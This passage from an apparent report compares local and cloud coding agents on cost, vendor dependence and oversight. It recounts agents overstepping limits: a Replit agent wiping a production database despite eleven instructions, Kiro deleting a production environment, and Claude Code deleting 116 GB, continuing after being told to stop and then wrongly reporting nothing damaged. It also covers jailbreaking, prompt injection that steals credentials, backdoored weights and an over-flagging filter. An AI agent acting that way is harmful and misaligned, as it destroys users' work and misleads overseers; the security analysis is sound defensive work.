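Singh already owned the MacBook Air he uses, so he had no hardware cost to recover. Owners like him save money from the first month if they can cancel or downgrade a cloud plan and don't spend too long on repairs. Each additional attempt costs almost nothing, which may also affect how freely they experiment and what they learn.

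A heavy API user who reached Uber's cap of $1,500 a month on one tool would recover the cost of a $5,000 card in under four months if a local model could take over all the work without taking the developer any extra time. If that time costs $165 an hour, about nine extra hours a month would cancel the saving. Local models are therefore best suited to repetitive jobs with thorough automatic tests, where their mistakes take up little of anyone's time.

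Even these users should compare the card with a cheap hosted model before buying. Peng and colleagues list MiniMax M3, an open-weight model far too large for a laptop, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the tokens used in the GLM period would cost about $276 with no caching discount. The card would take 19 months to become the cheaper option, or over 15 years if its owner used a tenth as many tokens. If a small model is good enough for the job, using a hosted one is usually cheaper than buying a card to run it.

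Companies can save money with shared hardware if they keep it busy and the additional repairs don't cost too much. Pegatron's figures met both conditions at mid-2026 API prices and Taiwanese wages.

The comparison with a subscription doesn't apply to people who aren't allowed to send their data to a cloud service, such as the survey researchers for whom Nixon and colleagues tested local agents. Their alternative is to write the scripts by hand. If their time costs $35 an hour, a $5,000 card pays for itself once it has saved them 143 hours.

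## Which dependencies end and which take their place

Some people would run a model locally even if it saved them nothing, because nobody could then take it away. In 2026, cloud users lost or nearly lost models because of a government order, a series of retirements and a quarrel between two companies. None of these events could have disabled a model that someone had already downloaded. But someone who runs a downloaded model still needs other people to publish its successor, maintain the software around it and make the hardware.

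Dependence on a provider is really several kinds of dependence, and leaving the cloud affects each one differently:

| Dependence | Who can cut off a cloud user, and how fast | Who can cut off a local user, and how fast | What a local replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider or a government, within hours | Nobody remotely, though a law or employer could forbid the model | A backup copy or another model |
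| Price | The provider, when it changes its prices | Nobody, once the user owns the machine | Nothing |
| Model version | The provider, usually after one to six months' notice | Nobody | Nothing |
| Data | The data's owner, by forbidding uploads | The data's owner, by restricting the machine | Approval for another machine |
| Updates | The provider, by withholding a new model | The publisher, by not releasing a successor | Another publisher's model and fresh tests |
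| Hardware | The provider, by rationing use | A breakdown, at once | A new card or computer |
| Know-how | The provider, by withdrawing support | Whoever set the system up, by leaving | Time to learn, or paid support |

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to a small group of security partners. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

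The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days, but customers were without Fable for 19.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, a programmer couldn't have predicted the suspension by judging how dangerous the model was.

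Fable came back with tighter restrictions. A new filter sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admits that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in tests by BridgeMind, a benchmarking group. Nobody has independently verified that result, and the drop is too large to take on trust, but some decline would fit Anthropic's description of the filter.

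An individual could replace Fable in minutes because the order covered only two models, but companies had more to check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that controls like these can apply to API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents, including any system that automatically sends a foreign employee's requests to the model. A firm would have to find every such connection before it could safely switch the model back on.

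### Models that retire on schedule

Providers give notice before retiring a model, but subscribers get less of it than customers who pay by the token. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from Codex on 14 October for people who sign in with a ChatGPT plan. Developers using the API could keep it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Subscribers had already lost GPT-5.4 at the end of August, after a month's notice. In its Codex release notes, OpenAI told them to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before the cutoff. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (2026) adds to that list every configuration file and named profile that specifies the old model.

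API customers usually get six months' notice before a model is shut down. OpenAI announced on 11 June that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December, about 16 months after the date on the model's first version. Any script that still calls GPT-5 after that will get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working the same day. These are the hardest to replace because the customer has to repeat the training on a newer model.

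Changing the model's name is often enough to move an ordinary script to a replacement. But GPT-5 accepts a reasoning setting called "minimal" that isn't listed for two of the recommended replacements. One of those two, GPT-6.1 Terra, can make tool calls only through OpenAI's newer interface, so a harness written for the older interface would need changes before it could use Terra.

Terra is also the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, and switching raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. TecAdmin suggests first trying the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper than GPT-5 mini was. A forced switch therefore doesn't always raise the bill, but someone has to test whether the cheaper model is good enough.

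Google instead redirects requests for some retired models to other models. From 1 December, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The user's code keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. ChatGPT users have seen similar substitutions. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, the user ShaggyBeats complains that a familiar setting switched to a newer model without warning. A reply on OpenAI's forum confirmed the change.

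For an unattended agent, a silent switch to a different model is probably worse than an error. A job that fails on its first request is easy to diagnose in the morning, but one that runs all night on a different model may produce work that looks normal. Its owner may then spend hours looking in the wrong place for the cause of any problems.

### The Cursor cutoff that never happened

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and it lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of control.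 OpenAI cited past violations by Musk's companies as its reason for not trusting SpaceX to follow its terms, and said Cursor would get no future models.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on how people can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

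Cursor's users never lost the OpenAI models they already had, but they could no longer be certain of keeping them, and OpenAI apparently withheld Astra from Cursor until the new deal. Users had 76 days to prepare for a cutoff, then nearly three weeks in which, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI had extended access without naming a new deadline.

Under the cutoff, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly. But a personal key can't restore several of Cursor's most convenient features, which use models that Cursor itself supplies (Popular AI, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, 2026). European law would have helped little, because its rules on switching cloud services protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX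 acquisition* (2026) notes.

Disputes like this may become more common. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a push toward tighter links between models and harnesses, because it strengthened OpenAI's Codex against a rival. The December agreement weakens that reading but doesn't refute it, since companies that sell both models and harnesses still compete with the customers they supply.

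### Outages and usage limits

Most interruptions are more ordinary. An outage at a provider stops all its users' agents at once and without notice, though usually not for long. Usage limits recur every week or every few hours, and they led Singh to move from Claude to his laptop. The cap on Fable shows that a provider can also change how much of a particular model a plan includes.

Local machines have limits too. At the 30 tokens per second that Raschka gets, a computer can generate at most about 2.6 million tokens a day, and fewer in practice because it must also process prompts. But no provider can lower this limit to save money or make room for other customers.

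### Why a downloaded model keeps working

A cloud provider can withdraw a model because every request goes through its servers. A local runtime loads the weights from the user's disk without needing the publisher's permission, so it would keep working even if the publisher took down the download page.

OpenAI's speech model Whisper allows an unusually direct comparison, because OpenAI published the weights and also offers the model through its API as whisper-1. TecAdmin reports that whisper-1 will leave the API on 26 February 2027 and that many transcription scripts still use it. Those scripts will stop working that day unless their owners change them. MacWhisper, the app Buckenham praises, runs a downloaded copy of the model, so it won't be affected.

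The licence also matters, since a user can have a working file without the right to use it. All eight models in the survey experiment use the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Nixon and colleagues. That licence allows commercial use and modification, and its copyright grant is irrevocable, so a publisher can attach stricter terms to its next model but can't withdraw the rights it has already granted. Some other open-weight licences are more restrictive, so a company should read the terms before it builds a workflow around a model.

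To keep access, the user needs saved copies of the weights, runtime and harness, and has to know that they work together without a network connection. A user who relies on downloading everything again after a disk failure still has part of the old dependence.

### Data that can't go to a provider

For some researchers, the rules on data matter more than the risk of losing access. Nixon and colleagues describe two kinds of restriction. Researchers now usually reach sensitive material, such as electronic health records, through trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems with very limited internet access where they must do all their work on the data. Other agreements let researchers keep the data on their own machines but often prohibit sending individual records to an outside service.

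Under the second kind of agreement, an agent on the researcher's own computer can read the records, run its script on them and fix the errors. A cloud agent, however capable, can't do that without breaking the agreement. This is the clearest case for running a model locally.

Other routes are also permitted. Nixon and colleagues mention approved secure cloud services and institutional servers. A researcher can also give a cloud model only metadata (such as variable names and what their codes mean) or an artificial dataset with the same structure, then privately run the script it writes. This makes the agent less useful because it can't test its script on the real data, and pasting error messages back to it could disclose some of the records. Running the agent locally is the only permitted option for researchers who want it to work directly on the records and whose institution has no approved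 server.

Running a model on a laptop doesn't help someone who must work inside a trusted research environment. Its operators would have to install a model and would decide which one to offer, when to upgrade it and how much computing power each researcher gets. No commercial provider would see the data, but the researcher would still depend on someone else for almost everything in the table above.

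### A few publishers, many of them Chinese

Raschka, Hessling, rvernica and Singh all run versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Microsoft built its November release around another version. A user who left an American provider for Qwen now depends on a single Chinese company for improvements.

Governments can interfere with that relationship too. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, the committees recommend banning these models from federal computer systems and work on federal contracts. The ban is only a recommendation so far. If it became law, a contractor's programmers would still have their Qwen files but would have to stop using them on federal contracts by the date the law set.

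People who use coding agents through the cloud can depend on Chinese publishers too. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so its customers were using a Chinese model through an American cloud service, and some of them probably didn't know it. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leaders, and that no American open model offers what the market wants at the right price. The claim about American models looks too strong for models that run on a single graphics card. In the survey experiment, Google's Gemma 4 31B did slightly better than the best Qwen model, and five of the eight models tested came from Google, OpenAI or the French company Mistral. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini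 has since become another option.

A programmer who had to give up Qwen could probably switch to one of these within a few days. Downloading the model would take less than an hour on a fast connection. Most of the work would be checking that the new model's tool calls suit the harness and that it handles the programmer's own tasks. Someone who had fine-tuned a Qwen model would lose more, since the fine-tuning wouldn't transfer.

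### Getting the next model

Users need only a disk and a suitable machine to keep a model running, but getting a better one depends, as Buckenham concedes, on a company that finds it useful to give one away. No licence obliges a publisher to release the weights of its next model. The publisher could offer the next version only through an API, delay the weights by a year or stop making models small enough for a single GPU. Local users' existing models would still work, but they would fall further behind cloud models every month.

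American chip policy could have a similar effect. UA.News reports that the US Commerce Department has announced a rule intended to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. If the rule works, the developers of Qwen and Kimi may have less computing power to train successors, though people who already have the current models would keep them.

Local users would run out of new models only if several publishers stopped releasing them, so this dependence is less fragile than relying on one provider. But the publishers have similar incentives. As small models become good enough to replace paid ones, more publishers may decide that giving them away costs too much.

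### How a frozen model falls behind

A model's weights stay the same while the software it writes code for keeps changing. The model's knowledge of programming libraries comes mostly from text that existed when it was trained, so if a library later renames a function, the model will tend to use the old name.

On 26 August 2026, for example, OpenAI removed its Assistants API, which programmers used to build chatbots and agents, and told them to move to the newer Responses API. A model from 2024, such as Singh's Qwen2.5 Coder, could have learned the Assistants API from its training data but not the Responses API. If asked to build a chatbot with OpenAI's service, it might write code that was correct in 2024 but now fails on the first request. It also wouldn't know the names of current models.

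An agent can often recover from this kind of mistake, because the program fails and the error message points to the problem. The agent can then read the library's source code on the user's disk or any documentation the user has saved, though this takes extra steps and fills part of a context window that may already be small. Outdated code that still runs is a bigger problem, because the agent gets no error when a default setting has changed or when programmers have abandoned a method as insecure.

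The user can also keep the project on the library versions that the model knows. That works for a while, but old versions stop receiving security fixes, and new colleagues or customers may need current ones. The problem grows faster in a project that uses this year's AI services than in one that uses stable, long-established tools.

Cloud models have training cutoffs too, but their providers keep replacing them. This breaks people's workflows and also keeps those people fairly up to date. Local users have to replace their models themselves. When Hackaday described Singh's setup in September 2026, one reader pointed out that his model was quite old and wondered whether a language model had recommended it, since their training data tends not to cover recent releases. Another said that a smaller Qwen3.5 model was much better at everything. Singh could upgrade for free, but he first had to find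 out about newer models.

### Runtimes, harnesses and hardware

A new model often needs a new runtime. For example, a runtime without code for Inkling 2 Mini's repeated layers can't run that model properly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM therefore affect which new models people can run and how soon. An old model will continue to work in an old copy of the runtime. Because llama.cpp and vLLM are open source, others could maintain them if the current maintainers stopped.

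Harnesses vary more. Someone who runs a local model in Claude Code still depends on Anthropic, which could change the program to suit only its own models. A company can also withdraw its harness. According to TecAdmin, Google has replaced Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, for most individual users. Raschka's one short configuration file suggests that switching harnesses is easier than switching providers, though the model may perform better or worse afterwards. Keeping an old harness indefinitely isn't safe, because it runs commands on the user's machine and will need security fixes.

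Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish them. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. The price is about 86 times the annualised revenue of $150 million listed in The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, so Nvidia presumably wants more than the current income. It may expect free models to increase demand for its graphics cards.

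That motive would give Nvidia a reason to keep Hugging Face open, but the company could still favour its own products in smaller ways, such as promoting models that run best on its chips. It already makes the RTX 5090 and the DGX Spark and publishes the Nemotron models. Someone who ran Nemotron on Nvidia hardware and looked for new models on Hugging Face would depend on Nvidia for the machine, the model and the catalogue. But the site's files are easy to copy elsewhere, and publishers can host their own. If Hugging Face became restrictive, users would lose a convenient catalogue and be set back a few weeks, but they would still have the models.

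No chip company can take back a graphics card it has sold. A card can fail without warning, though, and its owner then has to wait or pay a price that has risen steeply. Apple and AMD offer alternatives to Nvidia, but the shortage of memory chips affects the whole market.

The user also takes over the work of a provider's technical staff. When rvernica's files lost their line breaks, there was no support desk to call. Companies such as StartupHakk sell help with private installations, but a customer who can't maintain the system without them has exchanged one supplier for another. That is still an improvement if someone else can take over the maintenance, which requires written instructions and standard software.

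### Does a fallback give the user bargaining power?

A user with a spare local model can refuse a price rise for a cloud agent, but only to the extent that the local model can do the job. Suppose a cloud agent saves a programmer ten hours a month, a local model would save six, and an hour is worth $35. Without the local model, the programmer should be willing to pay up to $350 a month for the cloud agent. The local model is worth $195 a month after subtracting $15 for electricity, so a programmer who has it should pay no more than $155 for the cloud agent.

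A local model that does 60% of the work therefore cuts the most the provider could charge by more than half. If it saved only one hour, the provider could still charge up to $330, and the fallback would give the customer almost no bargaining power. The firmware experiment suggests that both situations occur, since the best local model matched gpt-5.4 on the easiest task but not on the hardest.

Even a good fallback doesn't let an individual negotiate. Providers set subscription prices for millions of people, so one programmer's refusal changes nothing. Cursor had much more to offer OpenAI and got a better result. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI relented because it wanted revenue from a popular coding tool before its stock-market listing, and because SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity. OpenAI hasn't given its reasons. If the guesses are right, Cursor's owner had bargaining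 power because it controlled customers and computers that OpenAI wanted.

Competition between providers protects most subscribers more than a local model does. When Anthropic suspended Fable, the obvious substitute for difficult work was another frontier model. A local model becomes more valuable if a problem affects every hosted model at once, such as when the user's internet connection fails or a government restricts several providers together. Programmers outside the United States have reason to take the risk of such restrictions seriously, because they were among the people the June order was meant to exclude.

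A fallback also has to be ready before anyone needs it. lezli01 hoped local models would take over when a subscription allowance ran out, but they couldn't keep track of the work. Popular AI warns against prompts, project rules, tests and agent workflows that work only with one provider on one platform. A programmer who does a day's normal work on the local model every month or so can find such problems and learn which jobs would have to wait during an interruption.

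It is hard to say how many programmers could do this. Raschka, Ellis and Böckeler explain why they run local models, but people who write about their setups are probably not typical. Glyph's claim that hardly anyone uses local models is only an impression. Download figures wouldn't answer the question either, since one person may download ten models and use none. It would be useful to survey programmers about how much of last month's coding they did with a local model and whether they had ever had to rely on it.

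## Who supervises the agent and who can stop it

A programmer who moves an agent off the cloud loses one supervisor, the provider. The programmer, any colleagues and the employer can still limit what the agent does, watch it and check its work. How much the loss matters depends on what each supervisor catches, and the humans did poorly in measurements from 2026.

At six in the evening, a programmer might give an agent a list of jobs on a company project, such as upgrading an old library and fixing whatever the upgrade breaks, and then go home. By morning, the agent might have made several hundred tool calls and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main project.

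| Stage | User | Employer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Chooses which actions need approval | Can impose settings on the machines it manages | Sets the default and may check actions automatically |
| During the night | Can watch and stop the agent, if awake | Can cut off company accounts and systems | Can refuse requests or suspend the account |
| In the morning | Can read, test or discard the changes | Can require a second reviewer | Can offer an AI reviewer |

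With a local model, the last column contains only the default settings, which the harness maker still chooses. The other two columns stay the same.

The user and the employer check the agent's work, for example whether a library upgrade is correct and safe. A provider mainly looks for customers doing things it forbids, such as writing malware, and seldom evaluates work like a library upgrade.

### Permissions before the run

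An agent normally has the same access to files as the person who starts it. It also inherits that person's cloud credentials and connections to production databases, as @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* points out. Running the model locally doesn't change this, because the harness carries out the commands wherever the model runs.

The harness usually requires the programmer's approval before running a command. An agent working overnight would stop at the first command that needs approval, possibly early in the evening, and wait until morning. The programmer therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without approval.

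Even when they're at the keyboard, Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of terminal users have written rules that pre-approve shell commands, and Anthropic considers most of those rules effectively unlimited.

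Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

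The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a real project. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic tested its auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode uses a classifier, a program that judges each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six that it let through, so testers and classifier together would still have missed 110, or about one in ten. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions, and it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

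The habit of clicking "yes" should carry over to local agents, since it seems to come from the number of requests, not from where the model runs. A slow model may make the habit worse, because few people would wait long just to approve file listings.

Auto mode carries over less well to local models because part of its protection runs on Anthropic's servers, where a probe scans web pages, files and tool output for hostile instructions. If someone connects Claude Code to a local model, nothing reaches those servers for the probe to scan. A second local model could judge the commands instead, but it would take up memory and slow down every step, and Anthropic's 89% figure doesn't show how well a small model would judge them.

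A list of permitted commands works equally well with any model, as long as the list is narrow. An agent allowed to run Python, for example, can do anything a Python program can do.

Another option is to check the plan. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. A programmer about to go home would probably do more good by reading a plan closely than by approving the first 50 commands.

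An employer can make some of these choices for all its staff. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, imposed auto mode on all 550 of its employees through central settings, and an administrator can also forbid it. Similar settings can restrict a local agent on a company laptop, but they don't apply to a model that an employee runs on a gaming computer at home.

### Watching the agent work

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for beginners.

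Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for interrupting slightly support The Decoder's view, because the interruption rate overstates how often users catch mistakes. In 32% of cases, people wanted to correct something or supply missing technical context. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

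These figures also come from runs much shorter than an overnight one. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even at the peak of the trend only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. All the sessions were interactive, so someone was usually there to interrupt. An agent running overnight has all the freedom that experienced users grant, but nobody is there to interrupt it.

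The same figures would be difficult to collect for local agents, because no company receives their sessions. Local use probably differs mainly in how people configure the harness, which could mean more oversight or less. Some local users adjust every setting, while others accept whatever gets the agent running.

### When the stop command fails

A user at the keyboard may still be unable to stop an agent. In October 2026, a Windows user reported on GitHub that Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of his files and projects. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), a helper agent was trying to remove temporary files but got the command wrong. The user told it to stop and received confirmation that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued, lasting about 50 minutes in total. Claude Code then checked that folders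 such as Documents still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders' contents were gone.

This is one user's account, but the failure is easy to understand because a command that an agent starts is an ordinary program on the user's machine and can keep running after the agent's loop ends. If Anthropic had suspended the account at that moment, it would have refused the agent's next request, but the deletion would have continued. Someone has to end the program itself or switch off the computer to stop it.

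Unplugging the network cable stops a cloud agent from receiving further instructions from its model, although any command already running on the user's machine will continue. A local agent keeps running. To stop it, its owner has to shut down the harness or the runtime, and should check before the first overnight run whether that also ends the commands the agent has started.

### Limits that hold while everyone is asleep

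Telling an agent not to do something does not reliably stop it. @IT reports that the founder of the SaaStr software conference told an agent from the company Replit 11 times not to change anything during a code freeze. The agent wiped a production database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records.

A limit is more dependable if it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. These are the most common measures, along with two that help mainly after something has gone wrong:

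| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Damage to files outside the agent's work area | Damage inside it, and anything the agent's credentials can reach |
| Restricted network access | Leaks of code and passwords, unplanned downloads | Deletion, and misuse of any service that stays open |
| Version control | Permanent loss of committed work | Uncommitted files, databases, anything outside the project |
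| Complete logs | Guesswork about what the agent did | The damage itself |
| Fixed model version | Unannounced changes in behaviour | Faults that this version already has |

Isolation usually means running the agent in a container or virtual machine, a walled-off part of the computer that holds a copy of the project and little else. If the Windows user had done this, the faulty command would probably have deleted only the copied files.

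An agent running in a container can still damage other systems if its credentials give it access to them. An engineer at Amazon Web Services asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in a tool that reports cloud costs. @IT reports that the agent had an operator's rights and chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The tool was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. A container on the engineer's laptop wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent's credentials let it delete an environment running elsewhere.

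Local models make strict network limits easier. With a cloud model, the user can block the agent's commands from using the internet, but the harness still has to reach the provider. A local user can disconnect the entire machine if the libraries and documentation that the agent needs are already on it. But many people will want to leave one opening so that the agent can download packages. OpenAI left an opening like that in the tests described below, and its agents used it to get onto the internet.

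Whatever causes a deletion, users need a copy of their work that the agent cannot delete. Version control, usually Git for programmers, lets them return to any committed version, but it protects only the files it tracks. The Windows user still had some of his projects because copies were on GitHub. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox. A Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season and had to start again from the raw footage because its backup system had failed.

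Local setups have an advantage in logging. A local user can record the exact text that went into the model and everything that came out, while a cloud user sees only what the provider chooses to return. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) describes open tools combined with open-weight models as fully private and fully auditable. But somebody still has to do the auditing, and an agent that can edit any file can also edit the log, so the log has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

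Keeping the same model version makes the log more useful, because if the agent makes a bad change, its owner can later run the same model on the same input to look for the cause. But any known weakness in that version remains until the owner installs a newer one.

### Hostile text and tampered downloads

An attacker can try to take over the agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or project file, which is known as prompt injection. The attack works if the agent treats the hidden text as a request from its user. @IT describes a related attack on Nx, a tool for managing large collections of code. Malicious code instructed AI agents on developers' machines to search for GitHub tokens and login keys and send them out.

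Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review switched on and 19.03% without it. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

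Trajectory Labs didn't test any open-weight models, but its results are still a warning to people who use them. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, about one two-hundredth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. So two frontier models that are both good at programming can differ enormously in how easily hidden text misleads them. The owner of a local model therefore can't tell much about its resistance from its coding scores, and would need a test of that model in the harness it runs in.

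When a new kind of attack appears, the owner of a downloaded model has to add a filter or switch models. However, an agent on a disconnected machine can't send passwords to anyone, even if it reads hidden instructions to do so, though it can still delete files or plant a fault in the code.

Local users have to trust the model file too. In principle, somebody could alter a model's weights so that it misbehaves only in chosen circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code in one kind of project. Nobody can spot this by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests might never trigger it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a download matches the file the developer published, but not that the published file was sound. It also can't verify a third party's quantized copy against the original, because quantizing changes the file's contents.

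In July, intruders found 14 exposed credentials that gave them write access to other people's accounts on Hugging Face, the main catalogue of open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with any public models or datasets.

Agents can also install malicious software. Language models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name. A person might hesitate over an unfamiliar name, but an agent with permission to install packages may download and run it when no one is watching. Restricting agents to a list of approved packages prevents this, whether they run in the cloud or locally.

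The tools themselves are another risk. In June 2026, an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance installed a popular AI coding tool from a tampered download. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* relays this from the company's account of the October theft of about $6.3 billion. Binance hasn't explained how the download contributed to the theft. A local setup needs a runtime and a model file as well as a harness, so its owner has more downloads to check.

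### Reviewing the work in the morning

When the programmer returns, the agent's pull request is waiting for review. Code review has taken up a growing share of programmers' attention for some time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 eligible people answered both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Code review was the only one of the six tasks in the survey on which respondents reported spending slightly more time on average.

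Vella and Blincoe compared the time people spent creating (designing, writing and refactoring) with the time they spent verifying (reviewing, testing and debugging). Among the people they could follow over time, the gap in favour of verifying grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The shift was modest but statistically significant, although no single task changed significantly. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI and evaluating and correcting its output.

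The survey measured what people believed about their own time. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. The second survey also came before most of the agents in this report, so it shows the start of the shift more than its present extent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried its AI label.

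| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

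Quality did not obviously collapse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss many defects, along with working code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and the company had an unusually generous budget for it, so other firms may see different results.

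AI-written code also seems to take more of a reviewer's time. At this company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label, though the number of review rounds was the same. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, by Zhong and colleagues, of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds with human reviewers than human-written code did. The results on rounds may differ because one comes from a single company, but both studies suggest that extra review by colleagues offsets some of the time an agent saves the developer.

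*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of programmers that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its agents that humans must not review code. He and colleagues found no visible rise in reversals with thinner review, which gives the first camp some support.

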